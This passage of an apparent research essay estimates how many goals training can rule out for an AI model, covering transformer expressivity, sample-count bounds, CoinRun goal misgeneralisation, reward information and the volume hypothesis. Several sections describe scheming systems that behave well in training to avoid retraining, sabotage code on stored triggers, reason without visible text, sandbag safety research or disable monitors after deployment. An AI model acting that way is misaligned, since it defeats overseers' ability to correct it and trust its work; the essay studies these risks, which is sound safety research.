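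Padding tokens are an alternative that takes less compute. Developers add these blank tokens to the prompt to give the network more room for parallel work. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that such tokens can expand what the network can compute. However, they don't add sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with fixed depth and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

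Repeating a block of layers adds depth. If the number of repetitions grows like log *n* and there is enough padding, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, whose circuits may also grow in depth like log *n*. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this requires the precision to grow too. With constant precision, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC¹, whose circuits have no threshold gates.

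| What the transformer gets for an input of *n* tokens | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| About log *n* written steps | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* repetitions of a block, with padding | Exactly TC¹ |
| About *n* written steps | Every problem for a machine with fixed states, and some others |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P |

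In practice, the context can run out first. A method that takes *n*² written steps would fill a million-token context for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Padding can also run out before depth does. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions checks whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way corridors. With 32 layers it has enough depth for 128 points, but it needs about *n*³ padding tokens for *n* points, so a million tokens are enough for only 99.

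In a standard transformer, any reasoning longer than one pass has to go through text, which people or other programs can inspect. That text may be misleading or unreadable, though, and some new designs remove the need for it. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) and *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describe networks that pass internal activity from one token to the next. If our model worked this way and passed on its final layer's activity, it could carry out a chain of about 2.7 billion steps over a million tokens without the chain ever appearing as text.

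### Goals that arrive in the prompt

The model can also read a goal while it runs. Its context can hold any of 200,000^1,000,000 full-length texts, or about 17.6 million bits. This is about one seven-thousandth of the bit count for the parameters, but it is still plenty for goals. The goal with three weighted concepts and 1,000 exceptions took 100,198 bits, which fit in about 5,700 tokens. Even a goal of 4 million bits would fill less than a quarter of the context.

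One set of parameters can, in principle, support a vast number of these goals. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) construct a transformer that can evaluate any TC⁰ circuit described in its prompt. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports the stronger result that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation if its prompt contains a suitable program and it can write enough steps. Such a network could pursue any goal that can be written as a program that fits in the prompt. If each context leads to at most one goal, full-length contexts can give one network at most 2^17,600,000 goals. The real number must be far lower, because most of these texts are gibberish and many others specify the same goal. Trained models also refuse or misinterpret some instructions.

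The count depends on whether we attribute these goals to the network alone or to the network together with its input. Suppose a coding assistant sabotages a program because its prompt tells it to. We could say that the network has one goal, to follow instructions, and that this goal requires sabotage here. The prompts then add nothing to the count. Or we could say that the network and the prompt together form a system that aims at sabotage, and count each pair separately. Counting pairs raises the ceiling across all parameter settings by only 0.014%, from 128 billion bits to about 128.02 billion. For a single network whose parameters we already know, it raises the bit count from zero to as much as 17.6 million.

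The better choice depends on what we want to rule out. A company that releases a model can't control its prompts, so it needs to know how the model responds to all of them, including requests for sabotage. Someone who runs an agent with one fixed set of instructions needs to know only what the model will do with those instructions. An argument that rules out rival goals for a network with one prompt doesn't rule them out for the same network with another prompt.

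An agent's notes complicate this further. It might write "get more computing time" in a file and read it the next day, and over many days its notes could hold far more than one context. Sheffield and colleagues' measure of depth treats such notes as part of the AI system, and the people and computers it interacts with as outside it. That boundary seems sensible for goals too. If the model always picks its most likely token, its parameters and the text it gets from outside determine its notes, so the notes can't add goals. If it picks tokens at random, each choice can add up to 17.6 bits. New text from users or websites can also add goals, so an agent that reads the web for months isn't limited to 17.6 million bits.

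### Do hidden goals cost too much computation?

Some researchers argue that training disfavours goals that need long-range planning or concealment, because the extra reasoning uses up computation. Carlsmith examines this argument for systems that behave well only to gain power later. Such a system has to decide to behave well and keep checking whether to stop, and if it sabotages work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught. A system whose goal is to do the task well doesn't need any of this reasoning.

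Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a deceptive system uses to decide to behave well. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 steps per pass, and supposes that the decision takes at least ten steps, during which the network makes no progress on its task. Ten steps are 0.1% of the available computation. By his estimate, even a complicated goal needs at most 0.0001% of the parameters, so he thinks a deceptive system probably loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from having a simpler goal. But these are percentages of different things, and nobody knows how much computation is equivalent to a given number of parameters in training.

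The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the network. If each of the ten steps took a whole layer, they would use almost a third of a 32-layer model. But the model might not have to repeat the reasoning. Carlsmith points out that it could store the conclusion "do well in training", or reason in parallel with its task. Checking for an opportunity is harder to avoid, and it takes more computation if developers keep setting traps that look like opportunities.

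It's also unclear how much training rewards speed. An ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token, whatever its goal, so it saves nothing by finishing its reasoning early. Training discourages extra reasoning only if it takes capacity away from the task, or if it lengthens the written steps and developers penalise length. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers whether a strong preference for speed could prevent deceptive reasoning. It also raises the objection that, if the tasks are varied enough, the fastest solution may be a system that learns as it runs. The preference for speed would then apply to that system, but not necessarily to whatever it learns, which might still be deceptive.

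Needing extra computation makes training less likely to produce a goal, but an argument by elimination can't treat this as a hard limit. If no setting of the parameters can carry out a computation in one pass, we can rule out every policy that requires it to be done in one pass, however the model was trained. But training may still produce a goal that wastes 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith thinks other factors, such as how much room a model has for written reasoning or when developers stop training, could easily outweigh such small differences.

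The two can work together, since in a standard transformer a plan that takes more steps than fit in one pass has to go through text, where a monitor might notice it. But some dangerous rivals need very little reasoning. A network that sabotages code whenever it sees a text from a stored list can compare its input with the whole list in parallel, so neither the depth limit nor the extra computation it needs does much to exclude it.

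## The limit from training data

Training data restrict a network's goals in two ways. First, each example rules out the goals that would have led to different behaviour on it. Second, training changes the parameters only in response to data, so the amount of information in the data limits the number of different networks that training can produce.

### How examples shrink the version space

The version space is the set of hypotheses in the hypothesis class that agree with every example so far. If the hypotheses are goals, a goal stays in the version space as long as a competent system with that goal would have behaved as training required on every example.

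Craven and Page (2018), in *Computational Learning Theory*, show how many examples a finite class needs. Suppose the class has *H* members, and call a member bad if it gives the wrong behaviour in more than a share ε of situations. A bad member gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets *m* independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. There are at most *H* bad members, so the chance that any of them survives is at most *H*(1 − ε)^*m*. This is no more than *H* times e^(−ε*m*), because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). If we want the chance of failure to be at most δ, it is enough to have

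*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose we tolerate an error rate of 1% and a failure chance of one in a thousand, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. For 2^50 goals, ln *H* is 34.7 and ln(1/δ) is 6.9, so about 4,160 examples are enough. Each doubling of the number of goals adds about 69 examples.

| Hypothesis class | Bit count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policies of the ten-room robot | 20 | 2,080 |
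| Goals with one concept | 50 | 4,160 |
| Goals with three concepts | 150 | 11,090 |
| Goals with three weighted concepts and 1,000 exceptions | 100,198 | 6.9 million |
| All settings of 8 billion 16-bit parameters | 1.28 × 10^11 | 8.9 × 10^12 |

The last figure is harder to reach than it may look from the token counts of language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but tokens from the same document aren't independent. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, 20 trillion tokens provide only 20 billion independent examples. A language model also never predicts every token correctly, so it isn't in the version space. For learners that make some mistakes, Craven and Page give a formula that replaces 1/ε with 1/(2ε²) and limits how far the true error rate can exceed the error rate on the examples. With ε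 = 0.01, the requirement for 2^50 goals rises to about 208,000 examples.

Restricting the class of possible rules can greatly reduce the number of examples required to guarantee a low error rate. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, considers inputs with 30 yes-or-no features. About 206 trillion rules simply require some features to be present and others to be absent. If the class contains only these rules, 752 examples are enough for a 5% error rate with 99% confidence. If it contains every possible rule, the same formula gives no useful guarantee, because it requires 14.9 billion examples and there are only 1.07 billion possible inputs.

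These formulas cover the worst case, and Craven and Page note that they are generally not tight. A network may generalise well from far fewer examples than the formulas require. However, Craven and Page also report that if a class can shatter *d* inputs, then for some distribution of examples, no learner can reliably meet the standard with fewer than (*d* − 1)/(32ε) examples. For such a distribution, a network that could shatter 29 billion situations would need about 90 billion examples.

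### What the guarantee covers

If the conditions hold, every goal left in the version space leads to the wrong behaviour in at most 1% of situations from the training distribution. Many goals may still be left, and the network may have any of them.

The warehouse robot shows why, because its four candidate goals led to the same choice every day of training, and a million more such days wouldn't rule out any of them. This is consistent with the formula, since all four goals have zero error on the training distribution and differ only on boxes the robot never saw. The textbook makes the related point that an adversary who chooses the examples could prevent a learner from ever telling the right hypothesis from a wrong one. Developers can produce the same result by accident if they always train in one kind of setting.

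An error rate of 1% can also hide a serious problem. A coding assistant that sabotages one job in a million has a 99.6% chance of sabotaging none of 4,160 random jobs. To rule out error rates above one in a million for 2^50 goals, we would need about 42 million examples. Even then, the assistant could sabotage any number of jobs outside the training distribution.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent on automatically generated levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles,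 so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal.

The share of coins collected can make such an agent look better at seeking the coin than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava more successfully.

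Like "run right," the goal of reaching the wall at the end of the level fit the training levels. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through. It went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates at the wall. The same data had therefore led two parts of one system to different goals, and neither part had learned to value the coin.

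The solution was to vary the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek the coin in the test levels. Raising that share helped further. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere.

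The agent in *CoinRun* missed the coin in about 41% of random levels. If 2% of training levels are random, an agent that runs right like this one fails in about 0.8% of all training levels, and its chance of getting through 850 levels without a failure is below one in a thousand. Requiring exact agreement would therefore soon exclude running right. But 0.8% is less than the 1% error rate in the table above, so the formula with ε = 0.01 wouldn't guarantee excluding running right, even though it is plainly the wrong goal.

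Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions gradually more likely, so a rival policy can survive some evidence against it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, and the agent learned to collect keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of the keys.

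The data don't explain the whole improvement in CoinRun. Countless rules fit the 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin as well as "get the coin" does, such as getting the coin unless it is in one of a few unseen places. The agents could have learned one of these rules, but they mostly went for the coin wherever it was. Their training must have favoured the simpler rule for some reason other than its fit with the examples.

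Examples without rewards can help too. *CoinRun* describes a second agent that kept learning in the test levels without getting any reward there, and it came to seek the coin. An agent can at least learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but someone must still produce levels where the coin is not at the end.

### Why training-gaming survives any amount of data

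Developers could fix the problem in CoinRun by building levels in which running right and seeking the coin required different actions. This doesn't work against training-gaming, where a system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal.

A coding assistant that writes good code only to avoid retraining behaves the same in every training task as one that aims to write working software. Suppose 2^40 of the 2^50 one-concept goals would lead a capable system to behave this way. Then even infinitely many examples could not reduce the version space below a bit count of 40.

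Adding new kinds of training tasks doesn't solve this problem. A system that behaves well whenever it thinks it might be in training will also behave well on the new tasks, so they can help developers tell which goal it has only if it mistakes them for real use. Behaving this selectively requires the system to know a lot about its situation and to plan competently, so the argument is much weaker for a system that can't do either.

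*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes two ways such a system could arise. In one, training happens to produce a long-term goal that correlates with good performance. Once the system understands that it is in training, that goal gives it a reason to do what training rewards. In the other, the system comes to understand that it is in training while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward. Training could then raise its score by giving it a long-term goal that motivates training-gaming, since it already knows enough to do this well. In that case, more training might make the problem worse.

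*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* analyses which motivations survive training by how strongly training reinforces them for the behaviour they cause. Its example is a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests it passes and the score another model gives its work. An agent could earn the highest possible reward because it wants reward itself, because it wants power after training, or because it has a collection of narrow habits, such as pleasing the scoring model and passing tests even when the tests are wrong. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that these agents behave the same way in training, assuming that only one way of behaving is optimal. After training, the agent that wants power might disable the systems that monitor it, while the one with narrow habits might do nothing unusual.

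Errors in the rewards might exclude the intended goal from the version space. Suppose one test in 200 is wrong and rejects working code. An assistant that always writes working software has only a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests, while an assistant that aims to pass tests can pass them all. The version space would then almost certainly include the goal of passing tests and exclude the goal of writing working software. Developers can avoid this by allowing some disagreement with the rewards, but this also lets in more unintended goals.

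Real training is less strict than this in both directions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models probably finish training without learning some ways to cheat that would increase their reward, because they never tried them. A system that wants power might also fail to maximise its reward. It might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or mistake a trap for a real chance to escape. Training could catch these failures, but nothing in the training data would distinguish a system that avoids them from the intended one.

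### How much information fits in an adapter

The training data also limit which networks training can produce. If the initial parameters, the training program and all random choices are fixed, the data determine the final network. If there are at most 2^*k* possible datasets, training can therefore produce at most 2^*k* different networks.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This limit is then too high to matter, because the parameters set a tighter one. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, estimates that such text contains about one bit of information per token. By that estimate, 128 billion tokens contain as many bits as 8 billion 16-bit parameters, and leading models train on far more tokens than that.

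Data matter more in fine-tuning, which adjusts a pretrained model for a particular purpose. Developers often freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of new parameters. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter for each weight matrix is a product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

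*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measures adapter capacity with the random-text method that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used for whole models. LoRA adapters on a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when the whole model was trained. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

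The capacity depends on where the adapter acts, but hardly on what the frozen model has learned. With about 37,000 parameters, adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers. An adapter on an untrained model stored 0.71 bits per parameter at first, because the model's outputs were too weak to make confident predictions. When the researchers trained one extra number to scale up the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the pretrained model.

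A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models and is a lower limit on capacity. The strict upper limit for 16-bit adapter parameters is 640 million bits, only half a percent of the upper limit for a full model with 8 billion parameters.

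### How much information rewards supply

Reinforcement learning usually provides much less information than an adapter could hold. In a common version, the model writes a complete answer, called an episode, and gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is only one bit, even though the answer may contain thousands of tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab makes this argument precise for policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards. Each training update multiplies a direction in parameter space that would make the model's answer more likely by the advantage, a number that measures how much higher the reward was than expected. The direction depends on the current model and its answer, so once we know the training history, it adds no information about the unknown reward function. Any new information about the reward function therefore comes from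 the advantage. If we round the advantage to one of *B* values, it carries at most log₂ *B* bits, however large the model is.

In one of the company's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, that is about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which is about 5.3 million bits at the same rate.

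| Source of the limit | Bits |
|---|---|
| Thirteen trained 16-bit numbers | 208 |
| Rewards in Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiment | 320,000 |
| Rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million |
| Rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits per parameter | 80 million |
| The same adapter, by its 16-bit number format | 640 million |
| All 8 billion 16-bit parameters | 128 billion |

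The reward figures are upper limits. If a model answers 91% of the questions correctly, each reward carries only about 0.44 bits, because success is expected. A model that never succeeds gets no information from its rewards. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the limit of about one bit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A model trained to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode.

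The experiment that trained only 13 numbers fits this account. Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem and three passes through the set, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers could hold only 208 bits, but training them was enough to score 91%, and training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%. Learning from worked solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and nothing in the training marks which details matter. Rewards repeatedly reinforce whatever the successful answers have in common, while the irrelevant differences tend to cancel out.

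These results may depend heavily on the model and the task. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, while Qwen gained about five percentage points from just one. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also tested the models only on mathematics.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* also compared the two forms of training. The researchers hid random codes in the training data, so that an adapter could give the right code only by storing it. With supervised training, where the model learns from the correct answers, the adapter stored 92% of the information when the codes had two digits and 60% when they had eight. With reinforcement learning, it stored none. The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so it was never rewarded for one. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training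 set, it guessed correctly at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can still store answers that the model already gives often. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both reached about 94% accuracy on a set of 2,000 addition problems. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. Rewarding an answer reinforces everything in it, so the one-bit limit on rewards doesn't limit how much of its own output a model can memorise.

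### Few bits can select a very different goal

The number of reward bits limits how many different final models training can produce. Suppose the base model, the questions, the training program and its random seed are all fixed. Then the first set of answers is fixed too. The rewards for those answers determine the first update, which determines the next set of answers, and so on until training ends. So *k* yes-or-no rewards can produce at most 2^*k* variants of the base model. A different seed could produce other variants, but the seed carries no information about what the developers want.

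Suppose the language model with 8 billion parameters goes through a run with 320,000 such rewards. It can end up as one of at most 2^320,000 variants, far fewer than the 2^128,000,000,000 possible parameter settings. But the run's own episodes aren't enough to test all the variants. At an error rate of 1%, the finite-class formula requires about 69 examples per bit, or 22 million in total. The run provides only one episode per bit, which guarantees only an error rate below about 69%. Developers would need further examples not used in training.

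A small number of bits can also make a large difference to goals. One bit is enough to choose between a robot that seeks the loading dock and one that avoids it, because a bit count measures the number of alternatives, however much they differ. Carlsmith estimates that a concept pointer takes only about 50 bits, and the run with 320,000 rewards provides 6,400 times as many.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about abilities. Pretraining provides far more bits than reinforcement learning, but most of them concern details that don't matter for a given task, while nearly every bit of reward concerns success at the task. The essay adds that a small move in a large model's parameter space can change its policy a lot, but that rewards can't supply enough information to teach a model language from scratch. Reinforcement learning therefore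 works well only when the base model can almost do the task already. The same may be true of goals. A few bits could redirect a model towards something it already understands, but they couldn't supply a complicated concept that it lacks.

This limit does exclude some rivals. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero could specify at most about 4,700 of the 25 million random triggers that might fit in the parameters. The experiment with hidden codes suggests that the real number would be close to zero, since a model is very unlikely to produce a particular random text and get rewarded for it. But a short trigger made from things the model already recognises, such as a date or a company's name, would take only a few bits to specify. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning could also teach the model a longer list of random triggers, because they train it on the texts themselves.

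The limit of 2^*k* applies only to changes that training makes to a known base model. To bound the final model's goals, we have to add the *k* bits to our uncertainty about the base model's goals. The base model comes from pretraining, where the data provide no tighter limit than the parameters do.

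## Giving the remaining goals probabilities

The limits from parameters, description length, computation and data all come from counting possibilities, without considering how likely each one is. Training might be a trillion times more likely to produce one goal than another, so a few goals could have nearly all the probability, even if many unlikely ones remained.

To get probabilities we need a measure, and the way developers build networks suggests one. They start training from parameters drawn at random from a known distribution, so we can ask how often such a draw would give a network that behaves in a certain way before any training.

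### Effective class size

A search method called Guess and Check draws fresh random parameters for a network until the network fits every training example. If random parameters give the correct rule with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* draws on average to hit that rule. The search may stop earlier at another rule that fits, so on average it tries at most about 1/*p* rules. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this as choosing from an effective hypothesis class with about 1/*p* members, even if the network could represent vastly more.

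If *p* is 2^−50, for example, the effective class is as large as the class of one-concept goals, so the same 4,160 or so examples are enough, however many parameters the network has.

A similar guarantee holds for learners that don't guess. Give each rule *h* a probability *p*(*h*) before looking at the examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits *m* independent examples with a chance of at most e^(−ε*m*). We can choose a different ε for each rule, so that this chance equals δ × *p*(*h*). The probabilities of all the rules add up to at most 1, so the chance that any rule with too high an error rate survives is at most δ. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the examples has an error rate of at most

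(1/*m*) × (ln(1/*p*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)).

When two rules fit the same data, the guarantee is stronger for the one that was given the higher probability in advance. The guarantee holds even if those probabilities were badly chosen, as long as they were fixed in advance, but it is useful only if training tends to find rules that were given a high probability. It also covers only the error rate on the training distribution.

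### Why simple behaviours take up more of parameter space

The smallest example from Szymanski and colleagues has four ReLU units in one layer, and each parameter is 1 or −1. Its 4,096 parameter settings produce 41 different functions, an average of 100 settings per function. But 676 settings produce the function that always outputs zero, while each of the four rarest functions has one. Random parameters therefore give the zero function 16.5% of the time and each of the rarest functions 0.02% of the time.

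The zero function is common because it leaves many parameters free. A unit with a bias of −1 never gets a positive input, so it outputs zero whatever its other two parameters are. If all four biases are −1, the remaining eight parameters can take any values, which accounts for 2^8 = 256 of the 676 settings. In the other 420, some units cancel each other out. Each of the rarest functions, by contrast, requires a particular value for every parameter.

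More generally, if fixing *k* bits of the parameters produces a function whatever the other bits are, then random parameters produce it with probability at least 2^−*k*. Functions that need few bits therefore tend to take up a large share of parameter space, which researchers call simplicity bias.

Larger networks also seem to be biased towards simple functions. Pérez, Louis and Camargo reported in 2019, according to Pakman and colleagues, that the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the functions get more complex. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues found a similar relation in random networks. When they changed the conditions so that the networks behaved more chaotically, the relation weakened and the networks generalised worse. Because the researchers changed the bias themselves, this is better evidence that it affects generalisation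 than a correlation alone.

However, simplicity bias favours simple rules whether or not they are the intended ones. For the warehouse robot, "fetch the red box" and "fetch the heavy box" might be about equally simple, and "go to the nearest box" might be simpler than either.

### The volume hypothesis

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step, so the probabilities for random parameters may not apply to trained networks. The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't, and that this is the main reason training finds them. If so, the network's architecture explains most of its generalisation, and gradient descent only has to reach a setting that fits without favouring some over others, as random sampling would.

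Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong claim about where training ends from a weaker one. The strong claim is that the chance of ending at a particular setting of the network's weights depends only on how probable that setting was at the start and how well it fits the data. They think this is false for real networks, because gradient descent moves much faster in directions where the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is steep than where it is flat, which distorts the probabilities within a region of good settings. They find the weaker claim more plausible, which is that the chance of ending up in a whole region is proportional to the region's share of the starting distribution.

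*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that the hypothesis can hold even if each good region is small, as long as there are many of them with similar generalisation. Likewise, a goal could be probable even if each region where networks have that goal is small, as long as there are many such regions. To find the goal's probability, we would have to add up the sizes of all these regions. Measuring the region around one such network would give only a lower limit.

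### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network's parameters and move in a random direction until the outputs differ from the original's by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per prediction. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They measure the distance in many random directions to estimate the size of the region within this limit, then use it to calculate the probability that random starting parameters would fall inside the region. They call this probability the local volume.

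For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, their estimate is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number with 360 million zeros. This is about 1.2 billion bits, which is 3.6 × 10^8 multiplied by log₂ 10 (about 3.32).

As an effective class size, this is worse than the ordinary ceiling, since 31 million parameters of 32 bits each take up only 992 million bits. It can exceed that ceiling because the starting distribution is uneven over the 32-bit patterns and makes large values extremely rare. If training moves a parameter far enough from zero, the chance of drawing a number close to it can be less than 2^−32. But much of the excess may come from the method, which usually underestimates the volume by an enormous factor.

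The underestimate arises because some directions change the network's behaviour much less than others. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its *n* axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume is 100^(*n*/2) = 10^*n* times that of a ball with radius 1. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it extends within the region to about 1.41 units. An estimate based on such directions is only 1.41^*n*, or about 10^(0.15*n*), times the ball's volume. With 31 million axes, this is too small by about 26 million orders of magnitude. Averaging over enough directions would correct the estimate by including a few extremely rare ones that extend much further, but it would require infeasibly many samples.

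To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for having done so. They find these directions from statistics that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. This method gave modestly larger volumes for Pythia. They don't know how close the estimated volume is to the true one, but a large error would probably be an underestimate. The estimate is correct on average and never negative, so the chance that it is more than a thousand times too large is at most one in a thousand. Overestimating the volume by a factor of a thousand would make the bit count too low by only about 10 bits. Numerical errors aside, 1.2 billion bits is therefore very unlikely to be much too low, but it could be far too high.

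The choice of 0.01 nats as the KL limit matters less than the size of the underestimate. On Pythia, the volume grew roughly in proportion to the KL limit raised to the power of half the number of parameters. If we extrapolate this, a limit 100 times looser would reduce the total by about 103 million bits, or less than a tenth.

### Networks that generalise badly on purpose

Absolute volumes may matter less than comparisons between networks. Researchers can compare an ordinary network with a poisoned one, which they train to do well on the training examples and badly on a separate set. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues in which poisoned networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. An ordinary network trained on the same task got 98.5% of new examples right. The poisoned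 networks were usually close to the ordinary one in parameter space, so neither a lack of bad networks nor their distance explains why ordinary training avoids them.

Scherlis and Belrose poisoned a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier and compared it with a normal one. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. It did so even when they measured volume using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. That would be very useful for elimination, since it seems to reveal a difference that no test on those images could. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the normal network's only after around 30,000 steps.

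Later attempts to use this difference failed. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, tried local volume on a benchmark of language models deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. The group expected small changes to the parameters to disturb a misaligned model more, because it might be reasoning about when to misbehave. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, and the difference was too unreliable to tell them apart. An older method, which adds random noise to the models' internal activity, distinguished them well.

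EleutherAI also used local volume to look for inputs on which a model behaved abnormally. They scored each method by how often it ranked an abnormal input above a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Treating inputs with small volumes as abnormal scored 0.38, and a more elaborate use of the volumes scored 0.57. The best method based on internal activity scored 0.76.

An earlier EleutherAI experiment tested whether local volume tracks simplicity bias. The researchers found that the volumes of random networks did not shrink with greater depth or larger starting weights, though both should give more complex functions and so smaller volumes. They then trained networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Networks with ReLU units and networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative, had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks eventually learned to generalise.

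These results undermine the practical proposal, because a measurement that can't identify models trained to be misaligned is unlikely to identify one that became misaligned by accident. EleutherAI has stopped pursuing the proposal. The results don't refute the volume hypothesis, though, because the estimates may be off by millions of orders of magnitude and the hypothesis concerns the total volume of all good regions.

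### Does training follow the volumes?

A more direct test is to compare trained networks with typical random ones that fit the same data. Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that, with at most 32 training examples, networks from Guess and Check generalised worse than trained ones. Another group used much more data and found that typical random networks often did at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tested training sets of sizes in between.

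They used image classifiers with 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each either 1 or −1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. Even the smallest network has 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to check, so a program moved through them by flipping a few weights at a time. As it went, it kept a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy was. It accepted moves to rarer combinations and usually rejected moves to much more common ones. Once it was visiting all the combinations about equally often, the estimate gave the number of settings with each combination, up to a constant factor. The longest run took 645 hours.

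The table gives the results for the basic design. "Typical random network" means the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training pictures. Random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Data | Training pictures | Typical random network | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
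| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap was 21 to 30 points with 30 pictures and 5 to 14 points with 600, across three designs and both kinds of picture. But for a deeper network on digits, it rose from 8.3 points with 300 pictures to 12.6 with 600.

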